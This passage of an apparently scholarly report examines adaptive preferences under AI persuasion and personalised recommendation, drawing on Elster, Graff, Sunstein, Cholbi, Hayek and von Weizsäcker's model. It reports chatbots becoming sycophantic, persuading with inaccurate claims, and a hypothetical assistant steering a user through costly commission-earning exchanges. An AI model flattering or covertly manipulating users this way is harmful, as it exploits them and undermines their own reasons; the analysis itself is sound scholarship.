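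Knowing about persuasion does not make it harmless either. Leo may know that the café chain pays the provider and still be unable, after a night shift, to think about anything except the café. Franklin and colleagues suggest a different test, based on people's preferences about how their preferences change. Leo may be happy for figures about rent to change his mind but not for tiredness to do so. By this test, he could object to pressure he fully understands and accept hidden help he had asked for.

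Even if both premises are true, Leo's desire need not be an adaptive preference. A will signed at gunpoint is as invalid as a forged one, but it isn't a forgery. Similarly, a desire produced by hidden persuasion may deserve as little weight as the fox's indifference to grapes without being the same kind of desire.

### Influence that nobody intended

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that "manipulation", the obvious word for a complaint about persuasion, fits many online influences badly. In Graff's example, Alice's feed shows her photographs of her friends at parties. She begins to feel that her own evenings are dull, and buys a concert ticket from an advertisement that appears at that moment. The software has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs.

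Standard accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to have a certain state of mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals the manipulator himself accepts. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice involving a wrong attitude to other people as decision-makers. Graff asks who has the intention or attitude in Alice's case. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are a poor guide to them. Each employee may truthfully deny having intended the result. It would also be unwise to base a case for regulation on the controversial claim that software has intentions.

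Jessica Pepp and colleagues have proposed an account of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. On their view, something can manipulate a person only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps to explain why it behaves as it does. This covers Alice's feed and excludes a friend who happens to invite her to the concert at the same moment. Graff thinks this is an improvement, but points out that we often cannot explain what a neural network does, and that this should not excuse a company from blame.

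Graff therefore proposes that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain. A landlord whose building collapses through neglect is to blame, whatever he intended. On this account, autonomy requires that people can act for reasons that really do count in favour of what they do and that fit their commitments and plans. Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. The concert may be worth attending, but if the feed keeps reaching her when she feels insecure, she will keep acting for reasons that are not really her own.

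The problem of intention arises less often with chatbots than with feeds, because someone may have instructed the chatbot to promote a product. But a chatbot can also flatter users without being instructed to. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic answers more highly, so developers who train models on users' ratings may make them more sycophantic without wanting to change anyone's plans. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a chatbot shifted people's opinions even when the chatbot had no instructions to persuade them.

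Graff's account explains what is wrong in these cases without appealing to a culprit's state of mind. The praise Leo receives is no reason to open a café, because he would have received it anyway. The chatbot that waits for his night shifts gives him real reasons, but at moments when they are likely to crowd out his plan to teach. Argument usually passes both tests. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice from an AI less often when it came with bad justifications, which suggests they were responding partly to reasons.

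But argument can fail Graff's test too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that the chatbot had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. If the chatbot's figures about rent are wrong, it has given Leo no good reason, however openly it argued.

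The requirement that reasons fit a person's plans is harder to apply. Leo has been a nurse for years, so almost any argument for a café conflicts with his existing commitments. But Graff allows that an autonomous person revises her commitments in light of new experiences or insights. We would probably have to see what Leo wants after a holiday to tell whether he has done this or has merely been tired for a month.

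The term "adaptive" therefore adds little here. If nobody intended the influence, "manipulation" may be the wrong word, but Graff can already explain what is wrong. Calling Leo's desire adaptive would wrongly imply that he adjusted it to a lack of options.

The one exception is when a chatbot convinces someone that an option is closed. On Elster's account, a person can adapt to an option's absence even if he merely believes it is closed. Suppose Leo once hoped to become a doctor. The chatbot wrongly tells him that no medical school would take him at his age, and a year later he says that doctors are arrogant and their work is dull. His indifference to medicine could then be adaptive in the same sense as the fox's indifference to the grapes.

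### Leo's desire on the five marks

Leo's options are not restricted unless a chatbot has convinced him that something is impossible. He may devalue the alternatives, especially if the chatbot keeps finding fault with them, but he could have them if he wanted. Unlike the fox, who decides the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, Leo rejects the alternatives because the chatbot has told him they are bad.

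The chatbot's influence on him may well be covert in the looser sense, and flattery is often covert in Colburn's strict sense too, but open argument isn't covert in either sense.

Whether persuasion makes his life worse depends on what the chatbot promotes, as the experiment with the two funds shows. Ordinary advice may make little difference. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed these topics said they had followed its advice, but the group's well-being was no better or worse than that of a control group who had talked about hobbies. The 75.6% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, since 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed its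 advice.

A chatbot's persuasion does not by itself make the conditions in which Leo formed his desire unjust. A provider that hides the café chain's payments wrongs him by how it persuades him, but that does not make the circumstances he started from unjust. If nurses in his town were so badly paid that he would have taken any way out, Cudd could object to those circumstances even if the chatbot had told him only the truth.

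## Tailored abundance and options that are never considered

A chatbot steered Leo towards the café and away from teaching, but nobody has steered Nora away from anything. She is a well-paid accountant in a large city, and an AI assistant picks her books, music, holidays and evening classes from nearly everything on sale. It predicts her tastes well, and she likes what it finds. But an option can be open to someone and still never cross her mind, so Nora's wants may have adapted to a shortage even though she has more to choose from than almost anyone before her.

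### Three ways an option can be missing

A career in a ballet company is unavailable to Nora, because she is 34 and professional dancers start training as children. A choir is available to her but never shown. It rehearses two streets from her flat and would take her, but her past choices suggest that she likes quiet evenings, so the assistant has never mentioned it and she has never thought of looking. She also knows of a sailing club that welcomes beginners and that she could easily afford, but she feels that it is "not for me". The people who sailed when she was a child were the people whose houses her mother cleaned, and she thinks of sailing as something for them.

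If Nora once longed to dance and now calls ballet silly, she is in the fox's position. Her lack of interest in the choir is different because, although she could join, she has never ranked it against anything. She therefore cannot have downgraded it, and like Owen with his essays, she has no frustration to relieve.

We can tell these cases apart by what it would take to change Nora's mind. A friend mentioning the choir might be enough, but mentioning the sailing club would achieve nothing because she already knows about it. She would probably have to spend an afternoon in a boat or meet a sailor who reminded her of herself. This is a problem for detecting adaptation by giving people back their options and seeing what they do. Nora has had the option of sailing for years, and the fact that she hasn't taken it up doesn't show that she has considered it fairly.

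### Preferences formed behind a filter

Ferejohn (1993), in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, describes three kinds of case in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have a government override the preferences people express as consumers. First, citizens may have made a considered judgement together, for instance about social justice, that conflicts with what they buy. Second, their preferences may have adapted to undue limits or unjust conditions. Third, their choices may damage their own welfare over a lifetime, as an addict's do. Only the second resembles the case of the woman without schooling, and nobody has put undue limits on Nora.

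Sunstein's later argument about the internet does apply to her. *Republic.com* (Sunstein, 2001) discusses the "Daily Me", the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's name for a newspaper that shows each reader only what she wants to see, such as sports highlights of her own teams and opinions she already holds. According to Herschbach's (2009) review of the revised edition, *Republic.com 2.0*, Sunstein thinks such a reader may be less free than she feels. He holds that freedom requires both being able to satisfy one's preferences and having formed them under suitable conditions, which include exposure to "an appropriately wide and diverse range of options". A perfect filter can satisfy every want people have while depriving them of that exposure. Sunstein has in mind the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who are formally free and "choice-happy".

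Sunstein intends this as a warning. In a letter answering the journalist James Fallows, he calls the Daily Me a thought experiment and denies having suggested that most people use the internet to narrow their horizons. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) opens by granting that people can now learn far more than before, and much faster. His main concern is democracy, which he thinks depends on citizens coming across views they did not choose to hear and having some experiences in common. But if he is right about how people must form their preferences to be free, that would matter even to someone with no interest in politics.

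It is hard to say how wide a person's range of options has to be for her to be free. Nobody considers everything she could do with a Tuesday evening, and a farm worker in 1800 had heard of far fewer ways to live than Nora has. If her range is too narrow for freedom, his certainly was. Sunstein could accept this and say that freedom is a matter of degree, and that Nora has less of it than she easily could. He would still need to say which options count, because adding one choir to Nora's list would widen her range more than adding another hundred pottery classes.

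Another difficulty is that people sometimes want a narrow range. A recovering gambler may block betting advertisements to protect himself from temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and it would be wrong to tell him that he needs to see more of them. But he knows what he is shutting out, whereas Nora, by asking her assistant for things she would like, agreed to miss things she could not have named. Her consent therefore counts for less than his, though it still counts for something, since she could have asked to be surprised.

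Even if Nora's range is too narrow, it doesn't follow that the state should widen it. Ferejohn describes a view he calls Burkean, which holds that it is hard to know how public policy affects what people want, and that officials would probably choose badly even if they knew. He observes that people who hold this view have no reason to be less suspicious of social and economic processes, so the view doesn't support leaving the matter to companies. In *Republic.com 2.0*, Sunstein himself prefers voluntary measures, which Herschbach doubts would be very effective.

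*Freedom* (Sunstein, 2018), a lecture, discusses the problem of "navigability", which is that people often don't know how to get where they want to go, whether in health, education or work. Sunstein thinks this is hardest on people in severe deprivation but can be significant for anyone. AI assistants should be good at solving it. If Nora wanted to sing, her assistant could find the choir, check the rehearsal times and write to the conductor. But it can help her this way only if she already wants to sing, and an assistant that gets people quickly to where they already want to go may also make them less likely to come across something better.

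### Cholbi on the desire to work

Nora's attitude to sailing is closer to the cases that the philosopher Michael Cholbi discusses. *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (Cholbi 2018) applies the concept to ordinary employees in rich countries, most of whom are not destitute. Cholbi starts from predictions that automation and other trends will leave fewer people with jobs, and asks whether governments should keep trying to give people the work they say they want. He argues that governments should give this desire less weight than others, because it is very likely an adaptive preference.

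Cholbi does not object to people adjusting their wants to their options. When your favourite coffee shop closes, it is sensible to stop wanting to go there. The fox was also right to walk away. If he has no chance of getting the grapes, the expected utility of jumping for them is zero, however much he likes grapes. His mistake was to decide without evidence that they were sour, and to leave for that reason.

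Cholbi thinks that most people with adaptive preferences never go through the fox's change of heart. Women in a sexist society usually grow up regarding university study as unthinkable, rather than discovering that universities are closed to them and then turning against study. By "unthinkable", Cholbi means that they know other people study but take it to be "not for them". He suggests that this attitude protects people's sense of being in control of their lives, because they don't count it as a failure to go without something they consider not worth having. He also thinks policymakers may discount these preferences, because the preferences rest on a judgement about what is valuable that the person has no good evidence for. Cholbi considers this worse than a mistake about facts, because our values determine what we try to do.

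Cholbi also requires that the person formed the preference under unjust conditions. This raises a problem that he thinks others have neglected, because a preference can form under injustice without being shaped by it. Someone who grows up under a dictatorship, for example, may love chess for reasons unrelated to the dictator. To tell whether injustice shaped a preference, Cholbi looks for what he calls underdetermination, where a person's overall judgement of something goes beyond her judgements of its parts, or even conflicts with them. If she dislikes nearly everything about a thing and still cannot imagine being without it, he suspects social conditioning.

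Cholbi argues that the desire to work meets all these conditions. Most people have to work to live decently, so their options are restricted. He thinks the terms are often unjust, because many jobs do not pay enough to lift a household out of poverty, and employers monitor their staff, restrict what they may say and have them sign away legal rights. Life without a job is unthinkable for most people, and politicians of the left and the right agree that the main purpose of economic policy is to create jobs. As evidence of underdetermination, he cites surveys of American workers. In one from 2008, fewer than half were very satisfied with any of six aspects of their jobs, including hours, income and pensions, yet 51% were satisfied with their jobs as a whole. In a RAND Corporation survey of more than 3,000 workers, at least two thirds had working conditions that did not match what they wanted,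 but four fifths found their work meaningful in some way.

These surveys are the weakest part of Cholbi's case. The 2008 figures compare being "very satisfied" with the parts of a job to being "satisfied" with the whole, so a worker who was fairly satisfied with everything would show the same gap. The six aspects also leave out colleagues, skill and the sense of being useful. A father may complain about lost sleep and laundry and still be right to be glad that he has children, because those complaints don't cover what he values about having them. Cholbi also mentions that lottery winners and retired people often go on working when they hardly need the money. Someone who thinks that work is worth having will take this as support, since these people had the option of stopping and turned it down. Cholbi could reply that a lottery prize does not remove the stigma of idleness, and that people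 who have found an option unthinkable for forty years will not start considering it just because they can afford it.

He expects that people who lose their work would also lose a source of meaning and might feel guilty. Rather than have governments simply stop trying to provide jobs, he wants a "soft landing" in which societies shorten the working week, lower the retirement age, put less emphasis on job training in schools and stop making benefits depend on seeking work. Following Khader, he thinks people can shed an adaptive preference once they see real alternatives to it. He also acknowledges that well-paid, skilled and unionised workers may already have a fair deal, and that employers or governments could fix much of what other workers dislike.

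This use of the concept is still uncomfortable. Sen and Nussbaum used it to argue that deprived people were owed more than they asked for, but a government that can no longer provide jobs could use it to excuse giving people less than they ask for. That government would have an obvious interest in concluding that people didn't really want to work. The reforms Cholbi proposes would keep his argument from becoming such an excuse.

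Cholbi's account shows that well-off people can also have adaptive preferences, so we cannot dismiss Nora's case because of her salary. Her attitude to sailing even shows a kind of underdetermination, since she likes wind, water, maps and working with her hands but rules out the one hobby that combines them. If it was unjust that families like hers had no access to such things, Cholbi could call her indifference adaptive, but she acquired it long before she had an assistant. His account does not apply to the choir at all, because she just hasn't thought of singing, which is different from finding it unthinkable.

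### Galbraith and Hayek on manufactured wants

Nora also has wants she would not have without the assistant. It once suggested a book about Japanese pottery, and she now spends a good part of her income on ceramics. Economists argued about such wants long before anyone could tailor an offer to one person.

*The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, claims that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself". Galbraith imagines demons that make a man crave silk shirts one morning and chamber pots the next. We would have every reason to find him the goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thinks rich societies are in this position, because people come to want what their neighbours buy and producers advertise to create new desires. He therefore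 argues that economists cannot justify more production by pointing to desires that production itself creates.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) agrees with Galbraith that production creates wants, but denies that this makes them unimportant. He says that our innate wants probably extend no further than food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody felt a need for novels before there were any, and Hayek did not invent his own taste for Jane Austen. He argues that if a want were unimportant because production had created it, literature would be worthless, and schools would be wrong to teach children to like poetry.

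Hayek is surely right that a want can be learned and still matter a great deal. But Galbraith also claims that producers cannot justify what they make merely by pointing to a want they created, and the example of literature does not refute this. The example persuades us because we already think Austen's novels are good, just as the music teacher defended her lessons by appealing to the merits of Bach. So Nora's taste for ceramics is no worse for having come from the assistant, but we can't defend the assistant merely by pointing out that she now has it.

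### What tailoring changes

Hayek's further argument depends more on how people sold things in 1961. He accused Galbraith of hinting that producers determine what consumers want, without using the word "determine". Hayek replied that every producer would like to do this, but each is only one influence among many, and the consumer still chooses between their offers. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". But he added that even if each consumer were under pressure from a single producer, other people's example would influence her much more and would soon offset any harm.

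Personalized AI weakens the first of these protections, the competition between sellers for a person's attention. In Hayek's day an advertiser showed everyone the same poster, and a rival could put another beside it. Nora's assistant draws on years of her choices and sorts the rival offers before she sees any. If its provider took money from a pottery supplier, she might never find out about a cheaper one. That influence still falls far short of determining what she wants. In the experiment with sponsored books, nearly four in ten readers resisted a chatbot that actively promoted those books, and Nora can change assistants or walk into a shop.

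Tailoring also affects whose example a user follows. As Brown explains, most social media recommenders in effect rely on how similar users responded to similar posts. So a user still learns from other people, as Hayek said she would, but the software picks people who are like her. An example with invented numbers shows how this might narrow what she hears about. Suppose that one person in 20 sings in a choir and talks about it. If Nora hears about the hobbies of 20 people at random, the chance that at least one of them mentions a choir is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only one in 100 of the people who share her tastes sings in a choir, and she hears about the hobbies of 20 of them instead, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, even though nobody has hidden the choir or criticized singing.

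Hayek's view that people learn almost all their wants from what others do makes this more worrying. If he is right, whoever selects what people see has a large influence on what they will ever want. That influence would be small if people had most of their wants from birth, since they would go looking for what they wanted. Galbraith feared that sellers would give people wants they would otherwise have lacked. Software that tailors everything to a person's existing tastes could instead prevent her from acquiring wants she would otherwise have had.

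The obvious reply is that something has always selected the options people encounter. Nora's grandmother learned what to want from one street, one church and one shop. Nora sees far more variety than her grandmother did, including ceramics from a country unfamiliar to her grandmother. Whether tailoring has narrowed a person's options depends on what she would have come across without it, and for many people that would have been less.

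### How a recommender can help people discover who they are

The strongest argument for tailoring is that it can show people something about themselves. Brown divides authenticity into two parts: acting on desires you endorse on reflection, and understanding what those desires are. He thinks recommenders often hinder the first, because they rely on clicks and viewing time, but can help with the second. His main real-life example is the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic".

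The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks something is wrong with learning about your own mind in this way, because a recommender relies on statistics about groups of people, and what someone believes or desires is for her to decide. Brown answers that this objection applies only to people who accept what an algorithm implies without thinking about it. House treated the recommendations as raising a question, which she then answered for herself, much as one might after a perceptive friend's remark.

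House's story is a good counterexample to the idea that tailoring always narrows. A newspaper that showed everyone the same wide range of articles might never have prompted her to ask the question. But the software could help her because what she watched and listened to already pointed in that direction. Some tastes develop only after a person tries something, and the software is much less likely to help Nora discover singing if nothing she has clicked on suggests that she would enjoy it.

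A recommender can also give people false beliefs about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her conservative relatives in order to stop. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means. An explanation might help Nora too. If she learned that her assistant never suggested sailing because few people from her part of town had ever taken it up, she might start to wonder about her own reasons.

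Giving users more control could also help, but Brown points out that if House had had to say what she wanted to hear before Spotify offered her anything, she would probably not have asked for a sapphic playlist. He suggests controls that also show users the patterns the software has detected in their behavior, for example by telling a user that she often engages with posts popular in some group and asking whether she would like more. This would help people notice tastes they already have, but to find the choir, Nora would need her assistant to occasionally suggest something it did not predict she would like.

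### Nora's case on the five marks

The choir and the sailing club would both have Nora, so her options are not restricted in the usual sense, but she considers only a narrow range of them. Elster would count a mistaken belief that an option is closed as a restriction. Nora's feeling that sailing is not for people like her comes close to such a belief, but never thinking about choirs does not. She devalues sailing only for herself, since she doesn't mind other people doing it, and she does not devalue singing at all.

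The narrowing is covert in the looser sense, because Nora has not noticed it. It is also covert in Colburn's strict sense, which requires that the explanation for her preference has to stay hidden from her. Part of the reason she prefers pottery to everything else she could do on Tuesdays is that she has never thought of the choir. She cannot learn this without thinking of the choir, and then it is no longer true. This result is odd, because the same holds for everyone, since we all prefer some things without having considered every alternative. If this counts as covert influence, covert influence is too common to be much of a complaint. Colburn could avoid the result by requiring that an influence be something that acts on a person, not merely the absence of a thought.

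It is very hard to say whether Nora's life is worse. She is busy and content making pots, and we can't know what her evenings would have been like if she had joined the choir. A company does her no injustice by failing to mention a choir.

The exception is when tailoring passes on an older exclusion. Software that learns from past purchases may leave the club out of Nora's suggestions because people who grew up as she did seldom sail. It would then help keep her, and later her children, indifferent to something that an unfair society first taught her to rule out. Cholbi could call that indifference adaptive and hold the provider partly responsible. Sunstein's complaint about the choir is that Nora is less free than she could be. That complaint does not depend on any injustice, and it would be just as serious if nobody called her preferences adaptive.

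## Adaptation to plenty in economic theory

Nora can buy as much pottery as she likes, and she is fonder of it now than before she owned any. Her fondness is not an adaptive preference under any of the philosophers' definitions, but it is under the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he uses the term for any tendency to favour what one now has. In this sense people can adapt to plenty as easily as to scarcity, and he thinks it is mostly good that they do.

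### A definition without deprivation

Von Weizsäcker starts from a difficulty in welfare economics, which judges an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also changes those preferences, economists are measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He believes this is why they have clung to the assumption that preferences are fixed. His answer is that preferences may still be a useful measure if we know how they change.

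He describes what a person has as a basket, a list of the amounts of each good she consumes. If she went on consuming basket x, her preferences would eventually settle down. He writes ρ(x) for the preferences they settle into and calls them the preferences induced by x. Her preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y:

- if she prefers y to x under ρ(x), then she also prefers y to x under ρ(y).

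The same must hold if we replace "prefers y to x" with "likes y at least as much as x". In his example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there.

The definition doesn't limit how attached she may be to what she has. She may prefer Berlin while she lives in Berlin and Paris while she lives in Paris, like the farm labourer who would come to prefer whichever place he lived in. Elster would be suspicious of such a reversal if it followed a change in her options, but von Weizsäcker regards it as normal.

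In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) notes that his use of the term is closely related to Elster's. The fox fits von Weizsäcker's definition because he has no grapes and prefers to go without, so he doesn't prefer anything he lacks to what he has. But the definition requires none of the five marks. It also fits a fox who eats grapes every day and loves them more each year, and a fox whose tastes never change, since fixed preferences are a special case of adaptive ones.

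Von Weizsäcker also doesn't use "adaptive" as a criticism. He points out that parents who make a child practise the piano are relying on her preferences being adaptive, because they expect her to like playing when she grows up. He thinks nearly everyone's preferences are adaptive. His evidence includes studies of how consumers form habits, and experiments in which people value a coffee mug more highly if they happen to own it.

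### Going round in circles

Von Weizsäcker's main result is about what he calls an improving sequence, a series of baskets in which the person always prefers the next basket to the one she has. In the simplest version of his model, she is fully used to each basket by the time she chooses again. If her preferences change, such a sequence might bring her back to where she started, and then we could hardly call it progress. This could not happen if her preferences were fixed.

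Preferences can fail to be adaptive with only two options. Suppose a woman prefers B while she has A, and A while she has B. If her preferences were adaptive, she would still prefer B once she had it. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive". If she wants each thing more because she lacks it, they are also what Elster calls counteradaptive.

Such a person is easy to exploit. In von Weizsäcker's example, a man sells his piano for €500, misses it, and pays €700 for a similar one. If someone then gives him €200, he is back where he began, although he agreed to every step. Von Weizsäcker expects most people to learn from such experiences, and he thinks evolution would have selected against those who didn't.

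With three options, something stranger can happen. Suppose the woman's ranking depends on what she has in the following way:

| What she has | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

When she has A she prefers B, when she has B she prefers C, and when she has C she prefers A, so three moves bring her back to A. Yet her preferences are adaptive, because the definition requires only that if she prefers something to what she has, she still prefers it once she has it. She prefers B to A whether she has A or B, C to B whether she has B or C, and A to C whether she has C or A. She therefore approves of every move in the cycle, both before and after she makes it.

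### What rules the circle out

The three-option example is von Weizsäcker's own. He uses it to show that adaptive preferences do not rule out circles by themselves. His first theorem says that they do so if preferences also meet three further conditions:

1. Continuity: if she prefers one basket to another, she still does after a small enough change in the baskets or in her tastes.
2. Non-satiation: she always prefers a basket with more of everything.
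3. Regularity: take any basket and any two different sets of tastes she might have. Under each set, the baskets she likes exactly as much as this one form a curve. The two curves must either be identical or meet only at that basket.

The third condition is the one that excludes the circle. Suppose A, B and C are monthly supplies of coffee and tea. None of them can contain more of both drinks than another, because she would then always prefer it, and in the table she ranks every pair both ways. So we can put them in order, with the most tea in A and the most coffee in C. (Any other order leads to the same contradiction.)

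Regularity then means, in effect, that if one set of tastes favours coffee more than another when she compares A with B, it also does so when she compares B with C. Her tastes when she is used to A and when she is used to C violate this condition. Between A and B, she chooses B when used to A, and A when used to C. B has more coffee than A, so being used to C makes her less keen on coffee. Between B and C, she chooses B when used to A, and C when used to C. C has more coffee than B, so here being used to C makes her keener on coffee.

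For more than two goods, von Weizsäcker adds an assumption he calls a triangle inequality. If a person can get from x to z by way of y, approving of each step, then she can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z, again approving of each step. He defends this by saying that people who resist change should not need a detour.

We can also see more simply why adaptation tends to prevent circles. Suppose we could measure a person's happiness, and that she gets the most happiness from any given basket once she is used to it. Each move in an improving sequence makes her happier at once, and getting used to the new basket makes her happier still or leaves her as she was. Her happiness rises with every move and never falls, so she cannot return to her first basket with her first tastes. Von Weizsäcker offers this only as an aid to intuition, because he wants a theorem that does not require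 measuring happiness. But when tastes change gradually rather than between one choice and the next, he needs a similar assumption, that getting used to a basket never makes a person like it less.

Regularity is easy to accept for two drinks, which a person can have in any proportion. It is harder to accept when the options differ in many ways, because she may care about one difference when comparing A with B and another when comparing B with C. If the options do not come in amounts, as when she chooses among three flats or three jobs, no mixture can serve as a middle step, and the theorem does not apply.

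### From no circles to a fixed ranking

Conversely, if no improving sequence is circular, preferences are adaptive. Part of this is easy to prove. If a person preferred y to x while she had x, and x to y while she had y, she could go from x to y and back, approving of each move. That sequence would be circular, so nobody can have preferences like the piano owner's if there are no circular improving sequences. Continuity and non-satiation exclude the borderline case in which she becomes indifferent between x and y once she has y.

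Von Weizsäcker's second theorem is the more useful one because it gives economists a fixed measure for comparing baskets. Suppose that, for any given prices and budget, a person's purchases eventually settle on the same basket whatever she was used to at first. If no sequence of improvements circles, we can then assign each basket x a number V(x) that does not depend on her past, with V(y) greater than V(x) if and only if some sequence of improvements leads from x to y. He calls V a "quasi-utility" function because it looks like a fixed set of preferences, although her actual preferences keep changing. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker 2014) sums up the two theorems by saying that sequences of improvements never circle "if and only if" preferences are adaptive, but this holds only under the conditions above.

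His two-good example shows how V works. Let z be the ratio of coffee to tea that a woman buys, p the price of coffee relative to tea, and w an average of her past ratios in which recent ones count most. He assumes that

z = b · w^μ · p^(−1/γ),

where b is her underlying leaning towards coffee, μ is the strength of habit (at least 0 and less than 1), and γ, which is greater than 1, measures how reluctant she is to replace one drink with the other. If prices stay the same, her habits catch up with her purchases, so w becomes equal to z. Solving for z gives

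z = b^(1/(1−μ)) · p^(−1/(γ(1−μ))).

A price change therefore has a larger effect in the long run than at first. If γ is 2 and μ is 1/2, as in his illustration, a 1% fall in the relative price of coffee raises the ratio by about 0.5% at first and 1% eventually.

Suppose that b is 1, that she starts with equal amounts of both, and that coffee falls to a quarter of the price of tea. If her tastes each month depend only on the month before, she buys 2 coffees for every tea in the first month, 2.83 in the second and 3.36 in the third, and the ratio approaches 4. Someone with fixed preferences who judged a basket by the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas would have bought 4 coffees for every tea from the first month. This product therefore serves as V for her, and an improving sequence can take her to any basket with a higher product.

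Suppose she is used to 12 coffees and 12 teas a month, and somebody offers her 22 coffees and 8 teas instead. Preferences that fit the equation rank baskets by w divided by the number of coffees plus 1 divided by the number of teas, and a lower total is better. At first w is 1, so her present basket scores 0.167 and the offer scores 0.170, and she refuses. But she would accept 16 coffees and 10 teas, which score 0.163. Once she is used to that basket, w is 1.6 and it scores 0.200, while 22 coffees and 8 teas score 0.198, so she now accepts the offer she refused before. Multiplying coffees by teas gives 144, 160 and 176 for the three baskets, so we could have predicted from V that she would reach the third by steps she liked.

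### Systems that settle people and systems that unsettle them

Applying these results to AI is this report's inference, not von Weizsäcker's. A system that gets people used to what they have meets his condition. If Owen wants more clips in his evenings, and likes such evenings even more once he is used to them, his preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. If the other assumptions hold, a series of changes he welcomes cannot return him to the evening he started with.

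A system that keeps people craving the next thing may break the condition. Suppose Nora's assistant earns a commission whenever she exchanges one tea set for another. It draws her attention to the glaze when she has set A, to the shape when she has B, and to the maker when she has C, so that her preferences follow the table. Each exchange costs her $10, so after three she has her original set and is $30 poorer. If the provider had asked her after each exchange whether she preferred the new set to the last one, she would have said yes all three times. If she had instead always wanted the set she had just given up, she would soon have noticed, and so would anyone who asked her whether she was glad she had switched.

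Companies and regulators can detect the two-option failure in such systems by surveying people's satisfaction after each choice. To detect the three-option circle, they would have to follow the same person through several choices and see whether she returned to where she started. None of the experiments on feeds and chatbots described earlier tested for such circles, so they are only a possibility so far.

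People can return to an old choice without going in a circle of this kind. After eating meat for several days, they often want fish, and then want meat again. Von Weizsäcker does not count this as evidence against adaptation, because over a longer period they prefer a diet containing both. Similarly, Owen's wish for a different video every minute does not show that the feed is leading him in circles, because he may still grow steadily more attached to watching videos over a year.

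A person can also fit the condition without enjoying what she has. Von Weizsäcker infers preferences from choices, so someone who chooses her AI companion more and more often counts as favouring what she has. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. On his definition, they may have adapted just as much as those who came to like it more.

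### Where the steps lead

A sequence that never circles can still end badly. In the coffee example, the woman could go from 22 coffees and 8 teas to 300 coffees and 1 tea, since the product rises from 176 to 300. She would approve of every step, and V would rise throughout even if ten coffees a day ruined her sleep, because V depends only on which baskets she can reach by steps she likes.

The absence of circles also makes it harder to get back. Her original 12 coffees and 12 teas have a product of only 144, so she could return to them only by taking at least one step that she disliked. Otherwise, somebody would have to offer her more in total, such as 18 of each. This protects her if she has ended up somewhere good, but traps her if she has not.

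To treat V as a guide to welfare, von Weizsäcker needs what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which is that people who can choose between staying as they are and an improving sequence prefer the sequence, provided they expect it not to circle. He considers this a weak assumption, since people generally want improvement even when they know their wants will change. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds it plausible for learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. Drinkers and smokers fit the definition of adaptive preferences well, because they want more of what they are used to. But someone who could foresee the whole sequence might well refuse to start it.

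Vanberg also worries that an official could use V to override people's choices. The woman used to 12 coffees and 12 teas refuses 22 coffees and 8 teas, though the second basket ranks higher on V. An official who took V to show what was better for her could impose the change at once, much as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Vanberg thinks this is hard to reconcile with von Weizsäcker's own concern for freedom. If we respect people's choices because they are theirs, Vanberg argues, we do not need a single correct ranking, and it does not matter whether their preferences are adaptive.

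Von Weizsäcker accepts that people can get stuck with a worse option than they could have. What a person settles on may depend on where she starts, and every small change may look worse to her even though a very different basket of goods would be better. He suggests that this is true of health care, since the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system and would not vote for either of the others. It may also be true of a smoker, who might need outside help to make the changes that would eventually leave him better off.

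This gives von Weizsäcker a test for advertising. Economists used to say that persuasive advertising distorts people's true preferences, meaning the ones they had before seeing it. He asks why the earlier preferences should be the true ones. He proposes that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people at an inferior resting place they would otherwise have left. We could apply the same test to the design of a feed or a companion app. Suppose that Owen would drift back to reading and be content with it if he got no notifications, but that he keeps watching clips because of them. If there is a path of improvements from clips to reading and none the other way, the notifications fail the test, even though he has never lacked anything.

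But for a new product, von Weizsäcker is willing to rely on what people prefer afterwards. He welcomes entrepreneurs who launch things that most people would have rejected in advance, and cites Apple under Steve Jobs as a prime example of a company that anticipated how its customers' preferences would change. When many people then buy the product, he takes this as agreement that launching it was a good idea. The maker of an AI companion could make the same argument, but would face the same objection as the operator of Owen's feed, that people who favour whatever they have might have come to approve of a worse product too.

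## Whether adaptation itself explains what is wrong

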